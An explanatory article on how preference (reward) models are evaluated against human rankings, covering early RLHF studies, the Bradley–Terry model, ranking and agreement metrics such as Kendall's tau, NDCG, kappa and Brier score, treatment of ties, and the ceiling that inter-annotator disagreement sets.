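# Evaluating preference models against human rankings of model outputs

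## Preference models and human rankings

A preference model predicts which of several AI-written responses people would prefer. Most papers call it a reward model, because its output often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns higher scores. Developers also use preference models to pick the best of several drafts, sort training data and compare language models. People could do all of these jobs themselves, but it would be slow and expensive. The training set for one early summarization project took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

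A preference model's scores are useful only to the extent that they match what people would have chosen. Researchers test this by comparing the scores with reference labels, which are choices, ratings or rankings that they kept out of the model's training data. These labels usually come from people, but in some tests they come from another language model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. A good result on those tests shows agreement with that model or check, which may not agree with people.

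### Origins, 2020–2022

Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and the method took its present form when they applied it to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid labelers to read Reddit posts and choose the better of two short summaries of each. They trained a preference model on these choices, then trained a summarizer to earn high scores from the preference model. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer's output to summaries written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

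The same paper checked its preference model in ways that later work followed. The team held back some comparisons and counted how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that labelers had picked. They also tested the model on news articles, which its training comparisons did not include. In another test, labelers improved summaries with minimal edits. The larger preference model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

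In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to a wide range of customer prompts. About 40 contractors labeled the data, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. To test whether the preference model had learned only the preferences of these particular labelers, the team split them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model picks the same response as the reference label, was 69.6% for the left-out group and 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. Most of what the model had learned carried over, at least to other labelers the company had hired through the same screening test.

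In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic studied how preference models improve with size. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then gathered roughly 160,000 human comparisons from open-ended conversations. The preferences in these studies came from fairly few people. When Bai and colleagues vetted their crowdworkers, about twenty of them accounted for some 80% of the data.

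### How people state their preferences

The most common task is choosing between two responses. The crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues chatted with an assistant, saw two replies at each turn, and continued with the one they found more helpful and honest. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. They also marked how strong each preference was. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it removes many of the pairs that are hardest to judge, so accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates how well the model predicts human preferences.

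Ranking several responses together gives more comparisons per response read than judging them two at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank them all. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. These pairs are far from independent, since a labeler who misjudges one of nine responses can get eight pairs wrong. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the preference model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the quirks of its training examples. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this.

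Labelers can also rate each response on its own. Ouyang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and Stiennon and colleagues used the same scale for a summary's coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Unlike a choice between two responses, a rating shows whether the better response is any good. However, raters have to judge each response against a standard they keep in mind, and that standard shifts.

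The best evidence of that movement comes from anonymous public voting. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a visitor types a prompt and reads replies from two unnamed language models. The visitor then picks a winner, calls a tie, or votes that "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes, all on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the sample on average, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within individual voters' own votes, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the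 votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

That is a good reason to prefer comparisons to ratings when labels come from different years. But Arena visitors each write a new prompt, so we can seldom tell from their votes whether two people would agree about the same two replies.

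Developers usually convert human judgments, whatever their form, into trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A trio records who won. To turn wins into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score *r* and assumes that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is

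$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, which depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the model incurs a loss, a penalty that training tries to shrink:

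$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the rejected response scores one point higher. Pairs already ordered correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect on the model.

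The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different amount to the scores for each prompt also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose a model gives scores of 3 and 2 to two answers to a cooking question, and 8 and 7 to two answers to a tax law question. It predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scored answer in both cases, but the loss gives no basis for concluding that the tax answers are better than the cooking ones. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

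Researchers can also test the formula's predictions. Among held-out pairs with a score gap of 1, people should have chosen the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues compared the predictions with their crowdworkers' choices and found a very close fit for preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models also trained on harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response more often than the score gap implied.

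Single scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce all three choices, because the score differences around the cycle add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports a test on four datasets constructed to contain such cycles. Bradley–Terry models, which give each response one score, reached between 50.0% and 62.9% accuracy, while an alternative that represents each response by several numbers reached 100%. Because the cycles were built in, the experiment does not show how often they occur in real preferences.

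Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear often in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

### Three designs

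The early teams all built value-head models. They took a language model, replaced the output layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that gives one number, and read that number at the end of the response. A critique-based model writes an assessment of one or more responses before it gives a score or a choice. A judge model is a general language model that a user prompts to score or compare responses, with no special training for the task.

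Terminology in the literature is less tidy. Papers usually call value-head models "discriminative" and models that output their verdicts as text "generative", as in *RRC* (2026). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes judge models as the most common generative kind, and another, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), groups judge models with critique-based models. The difference in training matters because only a specially trained model can have learned from the people whose choices it has to predict.

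### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the preference model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally penalize the language model for drifting far from its starting version, because the preference model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. When responses can be checked automatically, as in much of mathematics and code, developers can use that check as the reward instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, reserves its preference model for open-ended requests that have no such check.

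Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate preference model. It scores a response with the language model being trained. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under that model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that takes a great deal of computation. Because that term depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses. A language model trained this way contains an implicit preference model, and Lambert and colleagues tested many such models alongside explicit ones.

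In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 samples when they collected data this way.

Preference models can also filter and compare datasets. The *Rufus-Air* team scored the chosen and rejected responses in three public preference collections before deciding which to train on. One collection had high scores for both chosen and rejected responses, and another had the widest average gap between them. The Bradley–Terry loss controls the gap but not the overall level of the scores, because every prompt can have its own offset. This also makes it difficult to filter responses by a fixed minimum score. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two sets of scores that differ only by such offsets have the same best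 policy, meaning the ideal end point of training.

Judgments from people or models can also rank whole systems. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but with one score per language model instead of one per response. Leaderboards usually report these scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. A gap of 1 in preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena data, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes, which Chen and colleagues saw drifting.

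### Three levels of agreement

These uses call for agreement of different kinds, and a preference model can do well at one kind and badly at another.

The simplest test of agreement is whether the preference model gives a higher score to the response that people chose from a pair. Random guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

Best-of-n selection depends on within-prompt agreement, which is how closely a preference model's ordering of responses to the same prompt matches the human ordering. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for preference models, reports pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure that counts a success only when the preferred response outscores every alternative. With four responses, the preferred one has to win three comparisons. If a model judged each comparison correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the preferred response first only 51%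 of the time.

System-level agreement is agreement on the order of whole language models after many judgments are averaged. Whether a judge model gets this order right depends on how its errors are distributed as well as how many it makes. Suppose people prefer system A's answer on 60 prompts out of 100 and system B's on the other 40, and a judge model disagrees with them on 30 of the 100. If its errors fall evenly, A loses 18 of its wins and gains 12 of B's, so A still leads by 54 to 46. But if B writes longer answers, the judge model favours length, and all 30 errors fall on prompts where people preferred A, then B leads by 70 to 30. Pairwise accuracy is 70% in both cases, and in the biased case more prompts would only make the wrong order look more certain.

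## Measures of agreement between two rankings

Pairwise accuracy comes from two counts. Let *C* be the number of pairs that a preference model puts in the same order as the reference labels, and *D* the number that it puts in the opposite order. If there are no ties,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + D}$$

Pairwise agreement gives every pair the same weight, whether people found one response far better or could barely separate the two, and whether the pair contains the best response or the two worst. When people rank *n* responses to one prompt, the list contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and other measures can use the whole order.

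### Three ways to get two pairs wrong

Suppose people rank five responses A > B > C > D > E, which makes ten pairs. Three preference models order them like this:

- Model 1: B > C > A > D > E
- Model 2: A > B > E > C > D
- Model 3: B > A > C > E > D

Each model gets two pairs wrong. Model 1 puts B and C above A, model 2 puts E above C and D, and model 3 swaps A with B and D with E. All three have a pairwise accuracy of 80%.

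Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938, uses the same counts but subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so the denominator equals *C* + *D*. The share of right pairs is the accuracy and the share of wrong pairs is 1 − accuracy. Therefore

$$\tau = \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{accuracy}) = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

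All three models have a tau of 0.6. On a fully ranked list, tau is pairwise accuracy rescaled so that guessing averages 0 instead of 50%. With five responses, one more wrong pair lowers tau by 0.2, so a single list is weak evidence of how well a model agrees with human rankings, and researchers average over many prompts. They usually compute tau within each prompt before averaging, since pooling responses to different prompts would mix scores with different zero points.

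Spearman's rho depends on how far each response has moved. If *d* is the difference between a response's place in the human ranking and its place in the model's, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Model 1 moves A down two places and B and C up one each. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Model 2 moves E up two places and C and D down one each, which also gives 0.7. Model 3 moves four responses by one place each, so its squared differences add up to 4 and its rho is 0.8.

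The difference arises because rho weights each misordered pair by how many places apart people ranked the two responses. The sum of squared differences is always twice the total of these distances over all misordered pairs. Both pairs that model 3 misorders are neighbours in the human ranking, whereas models 1 and 2 each misorder one pair that people ranked two places apart. Rho's weighting makes sense if the distance between two responses in the ranking roughly tracks their difference in quality, but it may not, because even five nearly identical responses are ranked one to five.

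### The top of the list

Neither tau nor rho separates model 1 from model 2, but a developer doing best-of-n selection would care a great deal about the difference. Model 2 would hand over A, the response people liked best. Model 1 would hand over B. Top-1 accuracy measures exactly this, over *M* prompts:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{\text{prompts where the model's top response is the human favourite}}{M}$$

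Guessing which of *n* responses is the correct one has an expected accuracy of 1/*n*. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether preference models can find the one correct response among four, so its baseline is 25%.

Pairwise accuracy is a poor substitute for top-1 accuracy on any single list. If the human ranking is A > B > C > D > E, a model that ranks the outputs A > E > D > C > B orders only four of the ten pairs correctly but has the right winner, while a model that ranks them B > A > C > D > E orders nine pairs correctly but has the wrong winner.

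Top-1 accuracy makes no distinction between picking the second-best response and picking the worst. Some gentler measures appear in Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, an experiment with five responses per prompt and reference labels from another preference model. One is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the reference rank of the response that the model picked. Picking B earns 1/2 and picking E earns 1/5. Another requires reference scores as well as an order:

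$$\text{best-of-5 score} = \frac{\text{score of the picked response} - \text{mean score}}{\text{best score} - \text{mean score}}$$

Suppose people's average ratings for outputs A to E are 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1, with a mean of 4. A model that picks B scores (6 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 0.67. If the ratings are instead 7, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, the mean and the order are the same, but picking B scores 0, the average score for a random pick. Any measure based on ranks alone gives the same result in both cases.

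Search-engine researchers have long used a compromise called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which covers the whole list but gives the top more weight. Each response has a value, here 4 for A down to 0 for E. Dividing each value by log₂(position + 1) and adding up the results gives a total, which is then compared with the total for the ideal order:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i v_i / \log_2(i + 1)}{\text{the same sum for the ideal order}}$$

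where *vᵢ* is the value of the response that the model puts in position *i*. On this measure the three models finally come apart.

| Model's order | Accuracy | Tau | Rho | Picks the favourite | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B > C > A > D > E | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | no | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 2: A > B > E > C > D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3: B > A > C > E > D | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | no | 0.5 | 0.94 |

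Rho favours model 3, while every measure that emphasizes the top favours model 2.

### Correcting for chance

Judge models often give verdicts in categories, such as "first", "second" and "tie". How often two raters would agree by luck then depends on how many categories there are and how often each rater uses them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes this into account:

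$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k h_k m_k$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. *pₑ* is the sum of *hₖmₖ* over all categories, where *hₖ* is the share of human verdicts in category *k* and *mₖ* is the share of the model's verdicts in that category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

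If the human and model labels both split evenly between two choices, *pₑ* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. An even split in the human labels is enough to keep *pₑ* at 0.5. For example, a model that picked the first response 90% of the time would still match people by chance on half the pairs, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Researchers can get an even split by randomizing which response comes first. Kappa then equals 2 × accuracy − 1, the same formula as for tau, so reporting kappa alongside accuracy adds no information.

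Allowing ties changes how much agreement is expected by chance. If people and the model each choose "first", "second" and "tie" a third of the time, *pₑ* falls to 1/3, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The same raw agreement gives a higher kappa because less agreement is expected by chance. However, raw agreement usually changes too when raters can choose a tie.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on one set of expert comparisons. They equate 85% raw agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and give a chance level of about 1/3, but the kappa formula gives 0.78 for those values. Their raw agreement excludes the pairs that people called ties, so chance correction cannot account for the whole gap.

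Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label is very common. Suppose people and a model each choose the first response in 95 of 100 pairs, and agree on 90 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of judge models with deliberately lopsided validation sets, omits kappa for this reason. It reports raw agreement, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two choices, would be 0.80 in this example, and AC1 would be 0.89.

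The coefficients disagree because they define "chance" differently. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes one definition in which each rater tosses a fair coin and another in which each rater's coin has that rater's own bias. Neither definition is wrong, but the negative kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because the model matched people on none of the five pairs where they chose the second response. A test set in which people chose the first and second responses equally often would have exposed this without any dispute about coefficients.

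Kappa also differs from correlation when the verdicts are ratings. If people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but no rating matches and kappa is −0.23. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) computes both for this reason. A constant shift is harmless in a preference model, whose zero point is arbitrary, but it matters when a judge model's ratings decide which responses pass a fixed threshold.

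### What ties do

Ties enter the data in several ways. People vote for them, and many judge models can declare them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also ran each judge model twice with the responses in swapped order and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. A judge model's tie rate can also depend on its prompt. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a judge model declared ties on between 0 and 2% of pairs under two paraphrases of one prompt, and on 100% when the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched. Value-head models almost never give two responses exactly the same score because they output finely graded numbers.

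*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of programs that score machine translations, includes an example that shows how much the treatment of ties matters. People give six outputs the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A coarse model gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and a fine-grained model gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. People tie six of the 15 pairs. The coarse model ties the same six and orders eight of the other nine correctly. The fine-grained model orders all nine correctly but gives different scores to the outputs in the six pairs that people tied.

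The usual form of Kendall's tau for data with ties is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

*Tₕ* counts the pairs that only the humans tied, and *Tₘ* counts the pairs that only the model tied. Pairs that both tied do not appear, so a model gets no direct credit for matching a human tie.

| Treatment of ties | Coarse model | Fine-grained model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that people tied | 89% | 100% |
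| Half credit for every pair with a tie on either side | 73% | 80% |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Full credit for a matching tie, none for a mismatch | 93% | 60% |

The fine-grained model wins under the first two rules, the models score almost the same under tau-b, and the coarse model wins by a wide margin when matching ties earn full credit. The last rule is the fairest if people's ties mean that the responses are equally good. Penalizing a model for scoring one response higher makes less sense if people call a tie mostly to avoid a hard choice.

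Deutsch and colleagues compared 17 translation scorers, plus a dummy that called every pair a tie, using labels from expert translators who had marked errors. On English–German, a scorer built on GPT-4 tied about 70% of pairs. It ranked first by tau-b, sixth by an accuracy measure that gives credit for matching ties, and fifteenth by an older version of tau that counts a scorer's tie as a mistake.

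Tau-b is also undefined when a model gives every response to a prompt the same score, because the formula divides zero by zero. In practice, researchers drop that prompt from the average, so two models' averages can cover different prompts. In the study, the scorer MaTESe beat another scorer, Metric-X, by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 source segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X was ahead by 0.296 to 0.281. A developer could exploit this by rounding scores until all the responses to each difficult prompt tied and those prompts dropped out of the average.

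Deutsch and colleagues propose counting matching ties as correct and letting models with fine-grained scores produce ties too. Their procedure, tie calibration, tries many thresholds below which a score difference counts as a tie, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) uses this procedure on data in which an average of 56% of human rating pairs were ties.

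A drawback of tie calibration is that it chooses the threshold on the test labels themselves. A threshold fitted to one year's Chinese–English translations also did not suit the next year's, perhaps because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Accuracy that includes ties needs a correction for chance at least as much as ordinary accuracy does. On English–German, a dummy scorer that called every pair a tie reached 53.4%, while the best scorer reached only 60.5%.

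The treatment of ties can change which judge model ranks highest. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) compared eight judge models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Agreement ranged from 43.8 to 48.5% when ties counted as a third choice, and from 71.9 to 77.5% after excluding every pair that either the judge or the human voter called a tie. Qwen3-32B had the highest agreement without ties, at 77.5%, but the second-lowest kappa with them, at 0.16. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest kappa, at 0.23, but only the third-highest agreement without ties.

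The low figures came from the ties, not from the chance correction. Kargi and Salinas also computed a version of kappa that fixes chance at 1/3, and the values barely changed. People tied about 40% of pairs, while the judge models tied from 13 to 47%. Dropping ties therefore discarded at least two-fifths of the human votes. It also discarded pairs on which a judge model's verdict had flipped with the order of the responses, so the higher figure excludes some of the judge models' least reliable verdicts. Anyone reporting agreement without ties should say how many pairs remain, and should give each judge model's tie rate, as *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, does.

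### Predicted probabilities

All the measures based on order or categories treat a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. The Brier score does not. If *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that people will choose the first response in pair *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if they chose it and 0 if they did not, then over *N* pairs

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response scored 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning. The Brier score for that prediction is 0.07 if the higher-scored response wins and 0.53 if it loses.

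Models with the same pairwise accuracy can have different Brier scores. At 80% accuracy, a model that always gives its choice an 80% chance scores 0.16, one that is always 99% sure scores 0.20, and one that is always 55% sure scores 0.22. A model that can tell easy pairs from hard ones scores best, at 0.14, if it is 95% sure on half the pairs and 65% sure on the rest, and is right that often in each half. A judge model that gives only verdicts has no probabilities to test, but treating each verdict as certain makes its Brier score equal to its error rate, here 0.20.

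A related measure, expected calibration error, sorts pairs into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{N_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{average prediction}_m \right|$$

*Nₘ* is the number of pairs in group *m*. The model that always assigns 80% probability to its choice and the model that separates easy pairs from hard ones both have a calibration error of zero, because the metric measures only whether probabilities match how often the model is right on average.

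### Which measure fits which use

Pairwise accuracy suits data with one comparison per prompt. It also suits uses in which the preference model only has to pick the better of two responses, such as labelling pairs for direct preference optimization. For best-of-*n* selection, top-1 accuracy matches the task more closely, ideally at the same *n* that the developer will use. If people have rated the responses, the best-of-5 score, or its equivalent for another *n*, is better still because it measures how much quality is lost when the model picks wrong. Tau and rho suit cases where the whole order matters, such as when a developer sorts responses and keeps the top half. Rho is better than tau if large displacements do more harm than small ones.

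Choosing a measure for reinforcement learning is harder because training responds to the size of the scores, not just their order. Suppose one version of a language model always writes responses that score 5, while another writes responses that score 2 half the time and 7 the other half. The first version has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every score leaves accuracy, tau, rho and top-1 accuracy unchanged, but gives the second version the higher average, 26.5 against 25. The Brier score would change, since wider gaps between scores imply more confident predictions. It is therefore a useful addition to accuracy here, though only training experiments can show which measure best predicts the result.

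Kappa is appropriate when a judge model replaces a human annotator and has to return the same categories, including ties. The Brier score and calibration error are more suitable when a developer uses the gap between two outputs' scores to decide which pairs are clear enough to keep, or which to send to human annotators.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, computed Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau between preference models' rankings of 20 language models and a ranking from human votes. They excluded human ties when measuring accuracy on single pairs, and used a Brier score to check for overconfidence about the ranking of the language models. Rank correlation does not measure the distances between systems' scores. In the Chatbot Arena comparison by Kargi and Salinas, the judge models Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a rho of 0.968 with the human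 leaderboard, but Qwen3-32B's scores differed from the human Elo scores by 27.5 points on average and GPT-OSS-120B's by 47.4.

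## How far human judges agree with one another

All of these measures use the human labels as the correct answers, but a second person who reads the same two responses often disagrees with the first about which is better. In annotation studies, researchers measure how often this happens by showing some pairs to several people. The agreement rate limits how well even a perfect preference model can score.

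### Agreement rates since 2020

In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73%. Their rate was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model and about 80% when an AI-written summary was compared with a human-written one. Ouyang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who supplied their training data and 77.3% among a second group hired without the screening test. The much lower figure of 38% in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) comes from a task in which people picked the best of several summaries, so two people would agree by chance less than half the time.

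Human judges still disagree even when they are experts and take more time. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among 16 experts who compared long research reports, with three labels on each of 5,651 pairs. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel of 105 researchers compared AI-written research ideas and agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, with each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

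In three other studies, experts relabeled samples of votes from public comparison websites. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) covers text chat, *VisionArena* (2024) covers chat about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) covers code that voters could run before choosing.

| Study | Experts with each other | Public voters with experts |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | 90% | 73–78% |
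| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 74–83% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 77% | 72% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 83% | 80–86% |

Except in the first row, public voters agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. *VisionArena*'s figures drop to 59% and 56% when ties count as a third choice.

### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Suppose that each annotator, independently of the others, picks the majority's choice with probability *q*. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it:

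$$A = q^2 + (1 - q)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If annotators agree with one another 73% of the time, *q* is (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 0.84. A perfect preference model, which always picks the majority's choice, matches a single annotator's label with probability *q*, so it scores about 84% on individual annotators' labels and can't reach 100%. Its score is higher than the 73% agreement between annotators because only one of the two labels being compared is noisy.

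The formula assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the ceiling is the average of the pairs' *q* values, which can be lower for the same agreement rate.

| Pairs in the test set | Annotators agree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, 84% of people pick the majority's choice | 73% | 84% |
| On half the pairs 95% do, on the other half 67% | 73% | 81% |
| People are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | 73% | 73% |

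The ceiling therefore lies between the agreement rate and the value of *q* from the formula. For the research-report comparisons, that range is 71.4% to 83%. The team that collected them called 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on those labels, but that holds only in the extreme case in the last row. Their model reached 65.7%, so it may have had as many as 17 points left to gain, rather than 6.

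Their three labels per pair cannot narrow this range, because with three annotators the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate, regardless of how difficulty varies across pairs. With five annotators, that share would be 42% in the first case in the table and 49% in the last. Few datasets have that many labels, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to 50 prompts.

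In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, replacing one labeler's choice with the most common choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to 78% if labelers and researchers were equally reliable and all pairs equally difficult, and would not have risen at all if all disagreement came from pairs on which people were evenly split. The ceiling on that data was therefore probably nearer 83% than 72%, though sampling error makes this a rough estimate.

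### Models that agree with people more than people do

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. By the formula, 81% agreement allows a ceiling of 89%. GPT-4 therefore predicted one expert's choice better than another expert did, but a model can do this just by being more consistent than any one person, without using any information that people miss. The result also doesn't show whether the model's errors are scattered or all favour the same kind of response.

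Some comparisons are less fair than this one because they measure people against other individuals but the model against the majority, which is easier to match. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while a judge model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. But 56% agreement implies that an individual could match the majority up to 67% of the time, so most of the 16-point gap could come from this difference in measurement.

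*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a model's apparent lead over human raters remains under a fair comparison. The study used human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Six people had rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the 200 most disputed messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the median human rating, while people scored only 0.40 against each other. But when the team compared each person with the median of the other five, people scored 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

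A second problem was that picking out the items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable, but not a judge who played no part in the selection. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.43 above the human baseline. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, that person scored above the baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Over all items, the best judge model from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, though the difference on readability was not significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement, at least with the prompts from the original studies.

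Ties can also make judge models agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two judge models gave the same verdict as human annotators on 64% and 65% of comparisons between research ideas, while two humans gave the same verdict on 44%. Yet the two humans picked opposite winners only 10% of the time, and the judge models contradicted humans 10% and 7% of the time. Nearly all of the gap in agreement came from comparisons in which one side called a tie and the other picked a winner.

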